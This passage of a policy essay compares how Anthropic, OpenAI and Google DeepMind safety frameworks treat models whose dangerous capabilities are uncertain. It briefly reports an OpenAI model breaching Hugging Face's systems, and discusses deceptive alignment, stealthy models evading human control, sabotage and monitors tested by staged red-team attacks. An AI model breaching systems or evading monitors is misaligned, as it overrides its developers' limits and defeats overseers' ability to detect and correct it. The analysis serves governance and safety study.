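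Neither version 3.0 nor any later version has a clause that assigns a model to a tier when the evidence is unclear. Version 3.0 also has no next tier to assign the model to. Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe its existing protections. For future capabilities, it found lists of required controls too rigid and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make.

Those arguments appear in a three-column table that lists capability thresholds, Anthropic's own plans, and its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations contain the most demanding language. Under them, "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that, for instance, individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to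 following these recommendations.

For weapons, the strong argument differs from the old affirmative case, which was about capability and came before the threshold. The strong argument is about the danger that remains once a model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are working, so it more closely resembles the earlier Safeguards Report. The weapons recommendations include no instruction for a model that might or might not have reached the threshold.

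The middle column partly makes up for this. For known types of weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. A model that already has them should therefore keep equally strong ones even if a later test goes well, which the old clause did not require. For novel weapons, the company would extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use. The column does not specify which new models must have the protections while their abilities are in doubt.

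Anthropic treats doubt differently in the row on AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. The threshold is met when it is "plausible" that such a system could carry out sabotage with lasting catastrophic effects, even if nobody has shown that it can. Anthropic adds that the argument for safety may start simple, resting mainly on what the model cannot do, "if it is first required when the risk is merely plausible", and that it will need other support as the risk becomes harder to rule out. A developer following the recommendation would have to start arguing for safety while still unsure whether the system was dangerous, which was the main virtue of the default clause. The difference is that this argument, too, belongs to the right-hand column, while in the middle column Anthropic promises only to report on the risk.

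By contrast, the threshold for automated research uses rule-in wording. In version 3.4, which redefined the threshold, Anthropic considers it met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds. The company has made the threshold easier to meet by counting expected as well as observed acceleration, and by requiring only that automation is a plausible cause.

In an appendix, Anthropic itself commits to requiring the strong argument, and to delaying development as needed to get it, if it has built or is about to build a model past the automated-research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. In a second scenario, it commits to matching its competitors' safety measures if it has strong evidence that all of them can make strong arguments for their own models. Anthropic admits that it often will not know enough to tell whether a scenario applies.

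The 2024 clause led to more safeguards when Anthropic was uncertain about its own model, but this appendix leads to fewer obligations when it is uncertain about other companies' models. For example, if Anthropic believes it is probably a year ahead but can't be sure what a rival is training in private, it lacks clear evidence, so the commitment to delay does not take effect.

### What a Risk Report has to contain

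Much of what Anthropic used to put in Capability and Safeguards Reports now belongs in Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and any internal models that it decides could pose significantly greater risks. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and discuss "whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds". It must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

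These disclosure requirements are extensive, and some go well beyond the old regime. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create the same danger anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report, whereas under version 2.2 they only had to receive the decisions. Anthropic must also review how it decided to deploy internal models between reports and consider whether those decisions still seem reasonable.

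When it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, however, the wording doesn't place the burden of proof on either side. A company can meet the policy's requirements by discussing its beliefs about the threshold and concluding that it is unsure. In 2024, the document that decided a model's tier had to make the case that the threshold was far away. Anthropic now undertakes to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk", a phrase that suggests the burden may even have reversed.

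Risk Reports make it harder for Anthropic to withdraw a precaution quietly. Once a report describes a safeguard, the company must either follow that description or record the departure, usually in the next report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. If Anthropic reports that it has placed a model under ASL-3 while unsure whether the model has reached the threshold, it can later remove the protections without proving that the model is below the threshold, but it must disclose the removal.

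The reversal is clearest in the rules on outside review. Anthropic must complete a full external review when it has both concluded that a model crosses the automated-research threshold and redacted the public report so heavily that readers could not judge its conclusions. No review is triggered if the company merely cannot rule out that the model crosses the threshold. Yet a second opinion would be most useful in that case, because a developer that has already found the threshold crossed has settled the question that outsiders might have disputed.

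The later versions fixed some of this. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand a review of any Risk Report, including one about a model in doubt, and must approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions, but it also reduced the audience for the complete report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Version 3.1 states explicitly that Anthropic can pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, which was already true. The trust's review power and the freedom to pause allow action when a model is in doubt, but they don't require it.

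### Did Anthropic drop the default or move it?

On one reading, Anthropic abandoned the default. The company once committed to a particular course of action in cases of doubt, and it no longer does.

On the other reading, the burden of argument remains but has moved to the Risk Reports. The policy's wording supports this reading only modestly, but the reports support it more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight numbered claims, each of which the company has to defend. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the third is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. The report also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, including that the models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes. This amounts to an affirmative case, though the report doesn't call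 it one, and it covers more than whether a model can do an entry-level researcher's job.

Anthropic has also continued to take uncertainty into account in its decisions. According to a news item carried by Webull, an online brokerage, the company said in the August report that it was acting as though its models could significantly help relevant threat actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. This wording is close to that of the 2024 clause, which had lapsed six months earlier. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments would probably still support the lower rating, but chose the higher one because it was uncertain.

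These were choices, though, and whether the burden moved depends on what happens when an argument fails. The February 2026 report is a test case, because in it Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), whose reviewers had also seen non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By May, METR (2026) had written an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated.

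That effect is real, and more than outsiders could count on before. METR's opinion would not have activated the old clause either, since only the company's two officers could do that. But if the argument had been a capability case under version 2.2 and the officers had agreed with METR that it was inadequate, the model would have moved into the higher tier, whereas under version 3.0 the company had to write a better argument.

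A closer test came in the autumn, when METR examined what the August report said about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A rule-out policy would have required the higher tier, because a plausible crossing has not been ruled out. But that would have meant extra safeguards on models that both Anthropic and METR considered low-risk, and a company that wants to spend its effort on the largest dangers could reasonably object.

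Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November, Anthropic's documentation for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said the company believed the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The first statement matters more for the default, because it shows that Anthropic was uncertain whether a particular model had met the threshold and concluded that it had not.

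Anthropic dropped the default but kept much of the argument that used to surround it. Its staff have to explain more than they did in 2025, to more people and about more kinds of risk, but the framework no longer sets in advance what happens if the explanation is not good enough.

How much this matters depends partly on how literally readers should take these documents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he takes them seriously but no longer literally. He expects a leading developer to treat an obviously risky model as past the threshold even if it technically is not, and to rewrite or work around a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly. If he is right, the clause would have made little difference for models that were clearly dangerous or clearly harmless, but it would have mattered for models like Heron, where good judgement gives no clear answer and a company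 under commercial pressure still has to act.

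## OpenAI's wording from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has never included a default clause, whereas Anthropic wrote one and later removed it. Since 2025, however, OpenAI has been stricter than its framework requires, repeatedly putting models in the higher tier without finding that they belonged there.

### The 2023 beta: four levels and two scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published on 18 December, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. For weapons, a model was rated low if it was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, and medium if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help. It was rated high if it could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a weapon, and critical if it could help anyone do so. A model could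 also reach the top two levels in other ways, such as by helping an expert to develop a new kind of threat.

Each model got two scores per area. The pre-mitigation score described the model without safeguards and determined how tightly OpenAI had to guard it. For this score, testers had to look for the "worst known case", partly by fine-tuning the model for the misuse in question. For the post-mitigation score, they ran the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could release the model only if this score was medium or below, and develop it further only if it was high or below.

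The scale had no value for "unknown", and the beta had no instruction for cases where testers could not determine a score. OpenAI wrote that its approach would "err on the side of safety", but it meant only that worsening in one of the four areas was enough to trigger safeguards.

The release rule suggests that OpenAI had not thought much about unclear scores. OpenAI first limited deployment to models that had scored medium or below with their safeguards in place. It then restated this, "in other words", as a promise not to deploy a model that reached high until safeguards had brought it back to medium. The two versions are equivalent when the score is clear. When it is unclear, the first blocks deployment because nobody has scored the model medium or below, while the second allows it because nobody has scored the model high. The first version is therefore nearly a default-to-higher-tier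 clause, though probably by accident.

A worked scenario in the beta uses the second version. The testing team submits a report that raises a model's persuasion score to high and includes "a case with evidence from evaluations". The safeguards follow once the chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence. Staff who want the higher tier therefore have to argue for it, whereas under Anthropic's version 2.0 the argument had to come from staff who wanted to keep a model in the lower tier.

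Heron, the hypothetical model with the uncertain laboratory result, might even have been rated low under the beta. The beta's template scorecard, which OpenAI labelled as purely illustrative, describes a similar study in which undergraduates with some biology coursework write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and GPT. The scorecard gives a low rating for "no improvement in success rates". Heron's confidence interval includes zero, so a hurried reader could report no significant improvement and rate it low, although the same interval includes a gain of 37 points.

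The beta dealt with uncertainty about the future by covering models that OpenAI forecast would reach a level as well as models that had already reached it. In a second scenario, a better prompting technique leads the testing team to project that a model will be critical in cybersecurity within six months, once it finishes training. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has mitigations in place. But a forecast is a judgement that something will probably happen, so a team that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous has not made one.

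### Version 2: High and Critical

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2. It dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in its operations. It also dropped the post-mitigation score, saying that rerunning capability tests on a model with safeguards was a "flawed approach". The two remaining thresholds describe what a model can do, and the Safeguards Report covers how well OpenAI has contained it.

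High capabilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical capabilities create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent". Version 2 applies these thresholds in three areas.

| Area | High | Critical | Duties at High |
|---|---|---|---|
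| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
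| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research | Security controls |

Changing a threshold can make it harder to rule out, even if the rule for handling doubt stays the same. In the beta, a model could reach the critical level in cybersecurity in two ways, one of which was being able to exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Read literally, this meant a tester could rule out that route by finding a single project the model couldn't exploit. Version 2 refers instead to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so one failure no longer proves much. The new wording leaves more models in doubt, but it is more sensible, because a model that could break into most hospitals and power grids would be dangerous even if it failed against some obscure program.

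The duties in version 2 apply to models that "reach" or "cross" a threshold, which is rule-in wording. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Version 2 has no counterpart to the beta's stricter sentence, under which only models with a good enough score could be deployed.

### From test results to a determination

Version 2 has no default clause, though Section 3.3 would be the place for one. Under that section, staff run the automated tests before deployment and compile the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how the Safety Advisory Group interprets them. The group can then determine that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, determine that it has not and recommend no further action, or recommend what OpenAI calls deep-dive research.

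If Heron were OpenAI's model, its specialist-level answers to the easy questions would probably have put it over the preset warning scores. The group could not then rely on low scores to clear it, and would presumably ask for a deep dive, such as the study with sixty graduates. That study does not settle the matter either. The group could recommend another study, but OpenAI's wording does not assign Heron to a tier in the meantime or expressly delay its release until the research ends.

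Section 3.3 contains no default to the higher tier. High automated scores indicate only that a model "may have reached" the threshold, and OpenAI decides whether it has through "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The section does rule out the easiest way to clear a model like Heron, because it describes finding that a model has not crossed a threshold only for the case where automated scores stayed below the warning levels. A strict reader could infer that a model with higher scores might have to stay in the higher tier until deeper research clears it, but nothing in the section places it there to begin with.

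It also allows one in practice. OpenAI introduces the three outcomes with the words "these can include", so the list is not exhaustive. The group can recommend High safeguards for a model without determining that the model is High, and OpenAI did not have to amend the framework to start doing this.

Elsewhere in version 2, weaker evidence is enough for lighter duties, such as testing a model or starting work on its safeguards. OpenAI has to finish those safeguards before deployment only if the model reaches the threshold. This is a reasonable way to spend effort, but it would allow a model that might have reached the threshold to be released before its safeguards were finished.

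Once a model has crossed a threshold, the Safety Advisory Group must be "confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risk" to recommend deployment. If it is not confident, it can ask for more evaluation or recommend stronger protections. Version 2 therefore places a burden of proof on claims that OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, but not on claims that a model is too weak to need them. Even that burden is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, objects that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection applies more strongly to section 3.3, which does not require the group to be confident.

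### The instruction to halt

OpenAI had not yet written a list of required safeguards for the Critical level. Its instruction in all three areas was instead to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

On its own, the table requires OpenAI to stop only until it has "specified" a standard, which it could do on paper without building any safeguards. A separate sentence closes most of this gap by requiring that a Critical system have safeguards during development that sufficiently minimise the risk. Together, the two provisions mean that OpenAI has to stop, write the standard and meet it before going on.

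OpenAI also left it unclear how much work has to stop. The beta restricted further work on the model in question but exempted work that made it safer. Version 2 has no such exemption. Taken literally, it would also stop staff from training a Critical model to refuse dangerous requests, which OpenAI is very unlikely to have intended.

The biggest gap is in how the framework handles doubt about whether a model has a Critical capability. The instruction to halt applies to a model that has one. OpenAI extended the general requirement for safeguards during development to models it forecasts will reach Critical, but it did not expressly extend the halt to them, and it wrote nothing about a model it cannot show to be below Critical. Halting is the most burdensome duty in the framework, so a company would be most tempted to read an unclear rule in its own favour here. OpenAI faced this situation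 with Astra in August 2026.

### How "treat as High" became a practice

The first models OpenAI launched under version 2 were o3 and o4-mini. In their system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI reported that the Safety Advisory Group had determined they "do not reach the High threshold" in any area. This was an ordinary finding of the kind section 3.3 describes.

A few months later, OpenAI used different wording in the system card for ChatGPT agent. It said it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, activating the associated safeguards. It did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but had chosen "a precautionary approach". The GPT-5 system card repeated these sentences almost word for word, adding that OpenAI was acting "similarly to ChatGPT agent". It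 cites the earlier card as a precedent, rather than citing any provision of the framework.

OpenAI's 2025 wording explains why the company did not make a finding about ChatGPT agent, but not why it took precautions. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a weapon, but the same was true of every weak model it had ever released. It must have had another reason to take precautions this time. A rule-out policy would need the opposite statement, that OpenAI lacked good evidence that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI gave this reason for its precautions on Astra in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

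The consequence is clearer than the trigger. OpenAI activated the safeguards associated with High, with no reduced set for doubtful cases. Neither card's standard wording includes a way to return the model to the ordinary tier, so readers cannot tell what evidence would have been enough.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI first applied the practice in its planning. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag hacking exercises had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November. The company expected the rise to continue, so it was planning and testing "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" in cybersecurity.

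In the December statement, OpenAI promised only to prepare safeguards and test carefully, treating each upcoming model as though it could reach High. A default to the higher tier would go further, treating each model as though it had reached High and applying the safeguards. Version 2 already required similar preparation for a model that appeared likely to cross a threshold. In December, OpenAI newly made that assumption about all its upcoming models, before it had test results for any of them.

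The December statement also described High differently from version 2 of the framework. Under version 2, a model reaches High in cybersecurity by removing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. In December, OpenAI described models that could develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Assisting is easier than automating, but well-defended systems are harder targets than reasonably hardened ones, so a model could meet one description and not the other. OpenAI's precaution therefore applied to a slightly different threshold from the one in its framework.

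In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. By August, OpenAI's wording was becoming less clear about whether a High classification was a precaution or a finding. It wrote that month that it had "assessed" its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold. In September, it called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model "we treated as High". OpenAI may well have found that some of the later models reached the threshold, but these phrases do not show which ones.

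### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's 2026 framework for regulators might have turned the practice into a rule. It is the company's official framework under California's Senate Bill 53 and a public summary of the framework it keeps under the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May and stressed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

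It sorts models into three tiers in each of three areas: cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. In the first two areas, the definitions of Tier 2 and Tier 3 closely follow those of High and Critical. Tier 1 covers models that add little to what is publicly available or give only limited help. It has no tier for models whose abilities are unknown, and no instruction to use the higher tier when testers cannot decide between two.

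One definition comes close to a default-to-higher-tier clause. Tier 3 for loss of control requires, among other things, that a model be so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control", so the overseers' inability to rule out evasion is part of the threshold. But the model must also outperform the best human experts on most complex projects and demonstrate its stealth, so someone still has to show that it meets the threshold. OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

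A default to the higher tier would also have less effect here than in the Preparedness Framework, because the tiers carry no fixed lists of duties. OpenAI instead tailors its safeguards to the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must document its justification and any foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. As with Anthropic's Risk Reports, the company has to argue that the risk is acceptable, but there is no rule for which safeguards apply if the argument is weak.

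In a passage on residual risk, OpenAI undertakes to "incorporate appropriate safety margins" and gives as an example that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out. This allows a slightly more generous reading of the document. If OpenAI has committed to margins, and treating a doubtful model as High is one of them, then dropping the practice without a substitute might break the commitment. But OpenAI could substitute a lower warning score, which would be a margin in the ordinary sense and would not settle what to do with Heron.

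The same passage contains OpenAI's clearest explanation of why it might need a default. Some evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but "passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". For a model that does well on such tests, the document provides for the same "holistic judgment" as version 2.

### A written default and a customary one

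OpenAI's default is a custom that the company has followed for several important models and described publicly, so people now have some reason to expect it. If OpenAI had a model like Heron today, it would probably apply the High safeguards, but its framework would not require it to.

Under Anthropic's old clause, an outsider could at least ask whether the company had shown what the clause required. An outsider who thinks OpenAI has departed from its custom can only point to earlier models, and the company can reply that the new model is different. The custom also leaves a gap in disclosure, because OpenAI promises to publish information about its safeguards when a model is "beyond a High threshold", which does not literally cover a model that the company only treats as High.

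Several cases of caution are known, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure how consistently it follows the custom, because the precaution is visible only when the company takes it. If the Safety Advisory Group had serious doubts about a model but concluded that it was below High, the system card could report that conclusion in the same words that o3's card used, and readers might never learn of the doubts.

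Customs have advantages too. OpenAI could extend its precaution from biology to cybersecurity without revising the framework, and it could act on expert opinion that would not fit a rule about test scores. The custom may also be more durable than it looks. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most deployments should need few new ones. Once it has built the High protections for one model, treating the next as High takes relatively little extra work and avoids a difficult argument about whether it has to. The safeguards for Critical do not exist yet, so the custom would be much harder to keep there than at High.

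### The promised revision

Version 2 commits OpenAI to reviewing the framework at least once a year and updating it if necessary. The company also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. By then, it had made the first announcement about Astra, and another of its models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one and combines safeguards for training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewrite was under way.

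OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, called Astra the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity "under our Preparedness Framework". OpenAI had expected to update the framework before such a model arrived, but it does not appear to have published a successor to version 2 by early December. It had phrased this as an expectation and not a condition, so Astra's arrival did not oblige it to update the framework.

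OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, groups the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. The new framework may do the same, in which case more of the safeguards could apply to every frontier model at a given stage, whatever its test results. OpenAI would then have less need of a default, because fewer safeguards would depend on deciding which threshold a model had crossed.

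## Google DeepMind's wording, and the three frameworks compared

Google DeepMind handles borderline models mainly by trying to notice them early. Its Frontier Safety Framework has always included a warning threshold below the dangerous level. No version has a general default clause for models that staff can't place above or below that level, although one part of the 2025 text came very close to one.

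The company has published four versions of its framework: 1.0 on 17 May 2024, 2.0 on 4 February 2025, 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that 3.1 was still the newest version listed in late September. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still used the two kinds of threshold in version 3.1. No later version of the framework appears to have come out by early December.

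### What the alarm measures

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. In principle, a level is easy to rule out, because a model that lacks one necessary ability can't follow that path. But the definitions have come to depend more on outcomes. In version 1.0 (Google DeepMind, 2024), a model reached the first biology level if it could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. In version 3.1, a model reaches the weapons level if its help to people with low to medium resources results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

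Nobody can measure expected harm in a laboratory. Heron's trial measured a 13-point gain in novices' success rate. To apply the current definition, Google's staff would also have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many could obtain the real organism, and how much damage they would do. A larger trial would measure the gain more precisely but would not make the other three estimates any less uncertain.

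Early-warning evaluations test how close a model is to a CCL. An alert threshold is a test result which signals that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment, so where to set it depends on how often the company tests. Under version 1.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The *FSF Technical Report*, the official text of that version, estimates in a footnote that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

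If a model scores just below the alert threshold at an effective compute of 1, the next compute-based test comes at 6, so the dangerous level has to lie beyond 6 for the test to give warning in time. If fine-tuning between the tests adds as much as another doubling of compute would, the dangerous level has to lie beyond 12. Google DeepMind planned to test less often than Anthropic's first policy required, and it promised only an "adequate" buffer, whereas Anthropic's policy gave a figure. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced both testing intervals with an intention to test its strongest models "regularly".

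### What follows an alert

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind called the alarm a "pass" condition, which is confusing because a model that passed was one the company should worry about. After a pass, the company would write a response plan based on the CCL and the test results. Elsewhere in the same document, it promised to "apply appropriate mitigations to models that reach evaluation thresholds". Taken alone, that promise is stricter than a default clause, because the warning is enough to trigger safeguards and nobody has to decide whether the model has reached the dangerous level. If the early-warning tests had been the easy question sets, Heron would have received safeguards before anyone recruited the sixty graduates.

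The word "appropriate" was the problem, because the company had described five levels of security and four of deployment safeguards but had not yet matched them to CCLs. *DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the safeguards "aren't yet connected to eval results or other triggers" and that the testing schedule is only an aim. Both points are correct. The company called the framework exploratory and hoped to have it working by early 2025.

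Version 1.0 did cover the case where a model triggered an early warning before the safeguards were ready. The company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other measures such as more precise tests, so that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security.

Version 2.0 introduced the term "alert threshold" and the procedure that Google still uses. When a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL, analyses the risk and prepares a response plan. Google expected most plans to centre on the framework's safeguards, but a plan for a model still "quite distant" from the CCL could consist of more testing. The hold became something a plan "may involve" if the available safeguards were not good enough. Version 3.0 removed the hold.

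Under Version 3.1, Google may also respond to an alert by updating the alert threshold, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still distant from the CCL. This is sensible when an easy test has stopped being informative, but it means that an alert can lead to a less sensitive threshold, and Google decides when the model is distant enough to justify that. The glossary weakens the link between the alert and the model that caused it by describing response plans as preparation for "future models reaching a CCL".

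The text therefore requires an assessment and a response plan after an alert. It makes the CCL's safeguards the usual content of that plan but does not require them. Google would probably apply them to a model like Heron, which is neither clearly far from the CCL nor clearly at it, but it could leave them out without breaking the framework.

There is a second place where doubt could count against a model. Since version 3.0, Google has treated a model's risk as acceptable if the assessment "indicates no CCL is reached". "Indicates" is a weak verb, and many people would say that Heron's best estimate of 13 points, well under the threshold of 25, indicates that the model has not reached the CCL. A strict reader could argue that an inconclusive assessment indicates nothing, so Heron is not cleared. Anthropic's old clause required a compelling case that a model had not reached the threshold.

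### A presumption that lasted from February to September 2025

The exception is version 2.0's section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google DeepMind (2025) set two levels for this risk. A model reaches the first when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. It reaches the second when the company cannot detect or rule out that risk even while monitoring the model's outputs.

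The company then described two arguments a developer could make for safety. The first is that the model is below the threshold, so it cannot substantially undermine control. The second is that an automated monitor is good enough to catch malicious behaviour, which the developer could support with a control evaluation, a test in which a red team tries to defeat the safeguards. Once neither argument holds, "a model is deemed to have reached the second CCL".

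Suppose testers get mixed results on a model's stealth, so they can't argue that it is incapable. They then stage 100 acts of sabotage, and the monitor catches 70, but their safety argument required it to catch 95. Under version 2.0, the model counts as having reached the second level because both arguments for its safety have failed, even though nobody has shown that it could evade its overseers in real use. This rule-out reasoning appeared in a Google document while Anthropic's default clause was in force.

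It was incomplete as a default clause because it had a trigger and an exit but no specified consequence. The company's table of safeguards lists only "Future work" for the tier where the presumption would have placed a model. The company also presented the whole section as one possible approach, and said developers "should" make the two arguments without promising to make them itself.

Version 3.0 kept the definitions of the two levels but labelled them illustrative and set no rule about acceptable risk for either level. It dropped the two arguments and the presumption. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the new version and explained that it dealt with misalignment through fuller procedures for models that speed up AI research, but did not mention the presumption.

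They also wrote that Google had "sharpened" its CCLs to pick out the threats that need the strictest treatment. The level for AI research no longer depends on what a model could do, which removes one source of doubt. Version 1.0 covered a model that "could" significantly accelerate research, version 2.0 one that "can or has been used" to do so, and version 3.0 only one that "has been used" to do so. If staff suspected that an idle model could double the pace of research, the older wording would have required them to consider whether it had reached the level. Under version 3.0 it hasn't, because nobody has used it that way. The Gemini 4 Argon report accordingly finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which describes what has happened so far.

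### Tracked Capability Levels

In version 3.1, Google added two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) below the CCLs, for harm that is significant but not severe. The weapons TCL applies to a model whose help to people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks that cause this level of harm. The other TCL, Stealth and Situational Awareness, is the first deceptive-alignment level from 2025 under a new name. Google removed the second deceptive-alignment level.

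A model that reaches the weapons TCL goes through much the same process as one that reaches the CCL. In both cases, Google develops safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and releases the model only after an internal body accepts that risk. At the CCL, Google must also write a safety case, and it recommends a particular security standard, whereas at the TCL it only has to judge its security adequate.

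A lower tier can reduce the harm from uncertainty about the upper one. Suppose Heron's developer adds a lower threshold at a gain of 10 points and keeps the existing one at 25. Another model's interval runs from 12 to 32 points, so it has clearly passed the lower threshold and may have passed the upper one. Under rules like Google's, it gets safeguards and a review while its position relative to the upper threshold is still uncertain. If the developer wrongly decides that the model is below 25, the model goes without the safety case and perhaps some security, but it still has protection against misuse.

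This doesn't help with Heron. Its interval, from −10 to 37, includes both thresholds, so the developer can't tell whether Heron has reached either one. TCLs reduce the need for a default only when the whole interval lies above the lower threshold. They also separate two sizes of harm, which is harder to test than two sizes of gain. Watching novices grow a harmless organism reveals little about whether the harm from a real attack would be "significant" or "severe", and Google's glossary defines neither word.

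There is also no TCL for cyberattack. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, reports that the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattack but not the CCL, and that Google continues to apply safeguards. Google chose to keep those safeguards, since no lower tier required them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the TCLs an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

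The stealth TCL does more to address uncertainty, because uncertainty is part of its definition. A model reaches the TCL if Google finds that it cannot rule out a significant loss of human control because of the model's stealth and awareness. Google must then periodically assess the remaining risk, taking high-risk internal uses into account. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without further safeguards, it must add some, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. A fairly broad exception lets Google accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous, whatever its abilities. Judging a model's inclinations is at least as hard as judging its stealth, so Google could accept the risk from a model it is unsure about on the basis of another uncertain assessment.

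### Time before the threshold and doubt at it

An early warning gives the developer time to prepare. If successive models gain 5 points every four months, an alarm set at 10 points goes off about a year before a model reaches 25. In that year the developer can build safeguards, hire security staff and run a larger trial. But like any safety margin, the alarm does not determine which tier a doubtful result belongs in. It helps with that only to the extent that the extra year produces better tests.

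A default clause requires stronger safeguards but provides no time to build them. A developer that has this clause but no early warning might finish its tests on Friday, find that it can't rule out that its model has reached the threshold, and need safeguards on Monday that it has never built. It would then be under great pressure to decide that the tests had ruled this out after all.

Google could create a default-to-higher-tier clause by adding one sentence that treats any model reaching an alert threshold as having reached the CCL until the assessment shows otherwise. Outsiders could check this trigger more easily than Anthropic's if Google published its scores and thresholds in advance. Version 3.1 makes such checks harder than before, because an alert threshold may now be based on expert opinion as well as test results.

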